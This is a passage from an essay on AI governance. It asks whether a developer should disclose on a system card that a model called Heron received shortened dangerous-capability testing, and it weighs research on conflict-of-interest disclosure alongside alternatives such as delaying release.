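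Most of the label, including the number of days, the launch date and the role of the person who approved the release, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Naming the skipped area is more sensitive, because it tells attackers that nobody has checked whether Heron can help them. But they could find this out by using the model, and a bank that plans to run Heron on its network needs to know before it starts. If a gap is too dangerous to mention publicly, the developer should close it before release.

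### Whether candour pays

A developer that discloses reduced testing may look worse than a rival that tested even less and said nothing. Part of this disadvantage is fair, because customers can reasonably prefer a model tested for the full 30 days. The unfair part comes from the rival's silence. If every developer filled in the same fields for every model, including "30 of 30 days" for full testing, readers would notice a blank one. A single company can't make the others do this, but regulators or large customers could.

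People who rate companies can also grade testing and disclosure separately, so that a company with a poor test still gets credit for reporting it honestly. Staufer and colleagues scored reports only on how thoroughly each one described the evaluation. A report could get the top score for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying the lack of review.

#### Does disclosure encourage poor work?

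Disclosure could also make developers more willing to cut tests. Cain and colleagues found in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate because the client has been warned. They may also exaggerate to offset how much they expect the client to discount their advice. Since clients don't discount it enough, disclosure can leave them worse off. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure could make advice more biased.

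In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested disclosure when advisers had a reputation to protect. The advisers told clients about the values of different coin jars and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI developers compete too, but much of that competition rewards speed, and customers can't check how well a company tested its model.

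Cain and Banker (2020) review mixed evidence on disclosing conflicts of interest in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some studies suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. But Cain and Banker argue that many of the favourable experiments are unrealistic, because they make it obvious that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. A system card seldom makes anything that obvious, so developers shouldn't expect readers to correct for limited testing just because the card admits to it.

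These experiments are only indirect evidence about system cards. Readers can allow for a specific shortfall, such as 9 days of testing out of 30, more easily than clients can allow for an adviser's conflict of interest, because clients can't tell how far the conflict distorted the advice. The effect on the developer is more worrying, because a manager who knows that a shortened test will be disclosed on the label may feel less obliged to extend it, much as the advisers felt free to exaggerate.

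Three parts of the label make it harder for the developer to use the disclosure as an excuse. The narrower conclusion prevents it from keeping its full claim and merely adding a caveat. The deadline means it still has to finish the remaining work, and the named decision-maker has to answer for the next shortfall as well. A running count of skipped tests would also help. A prominent label also gives the developer some reason to test for longer and avoid the admission altogether. None of the experiments tested labels like this one, so it is uncertain how much they would help.

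#### When a label is not enough

Disclosure helps people who can read it and choose another model. Most victims of a biological attack or a cyberattack on a hospital would never have used Heron or seen its system card, so they couldn't protect themselves by reading that the developer skipped a test. For these risks, honest disclosure cannot replace safeguards or delaying the release.

On 11 March, Heron's developer could have decided to delay the launch until testing was finished. If testing had continued without a break, the remaining 21 working days would have ended on 9 April, about three weeks after the launch date, although checking the final version might have taken longer. The company could also have released the model only to a small group of known customers until then, or assumed that Heron was over both thresholds and applied the stronger safeguards from the start, as OpenAI has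 done when it could not rule out a dangerous capability. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, only a delay would have worked, because it couldn't take the model back after a bad result in April.

Launching with a disclosure that some tests are missing is easier to defend when those tests cover a minor risk, or when the safeguards would be adequate even if the tests went badly. If a bad result would stop the launch, the developer should run the tests first.
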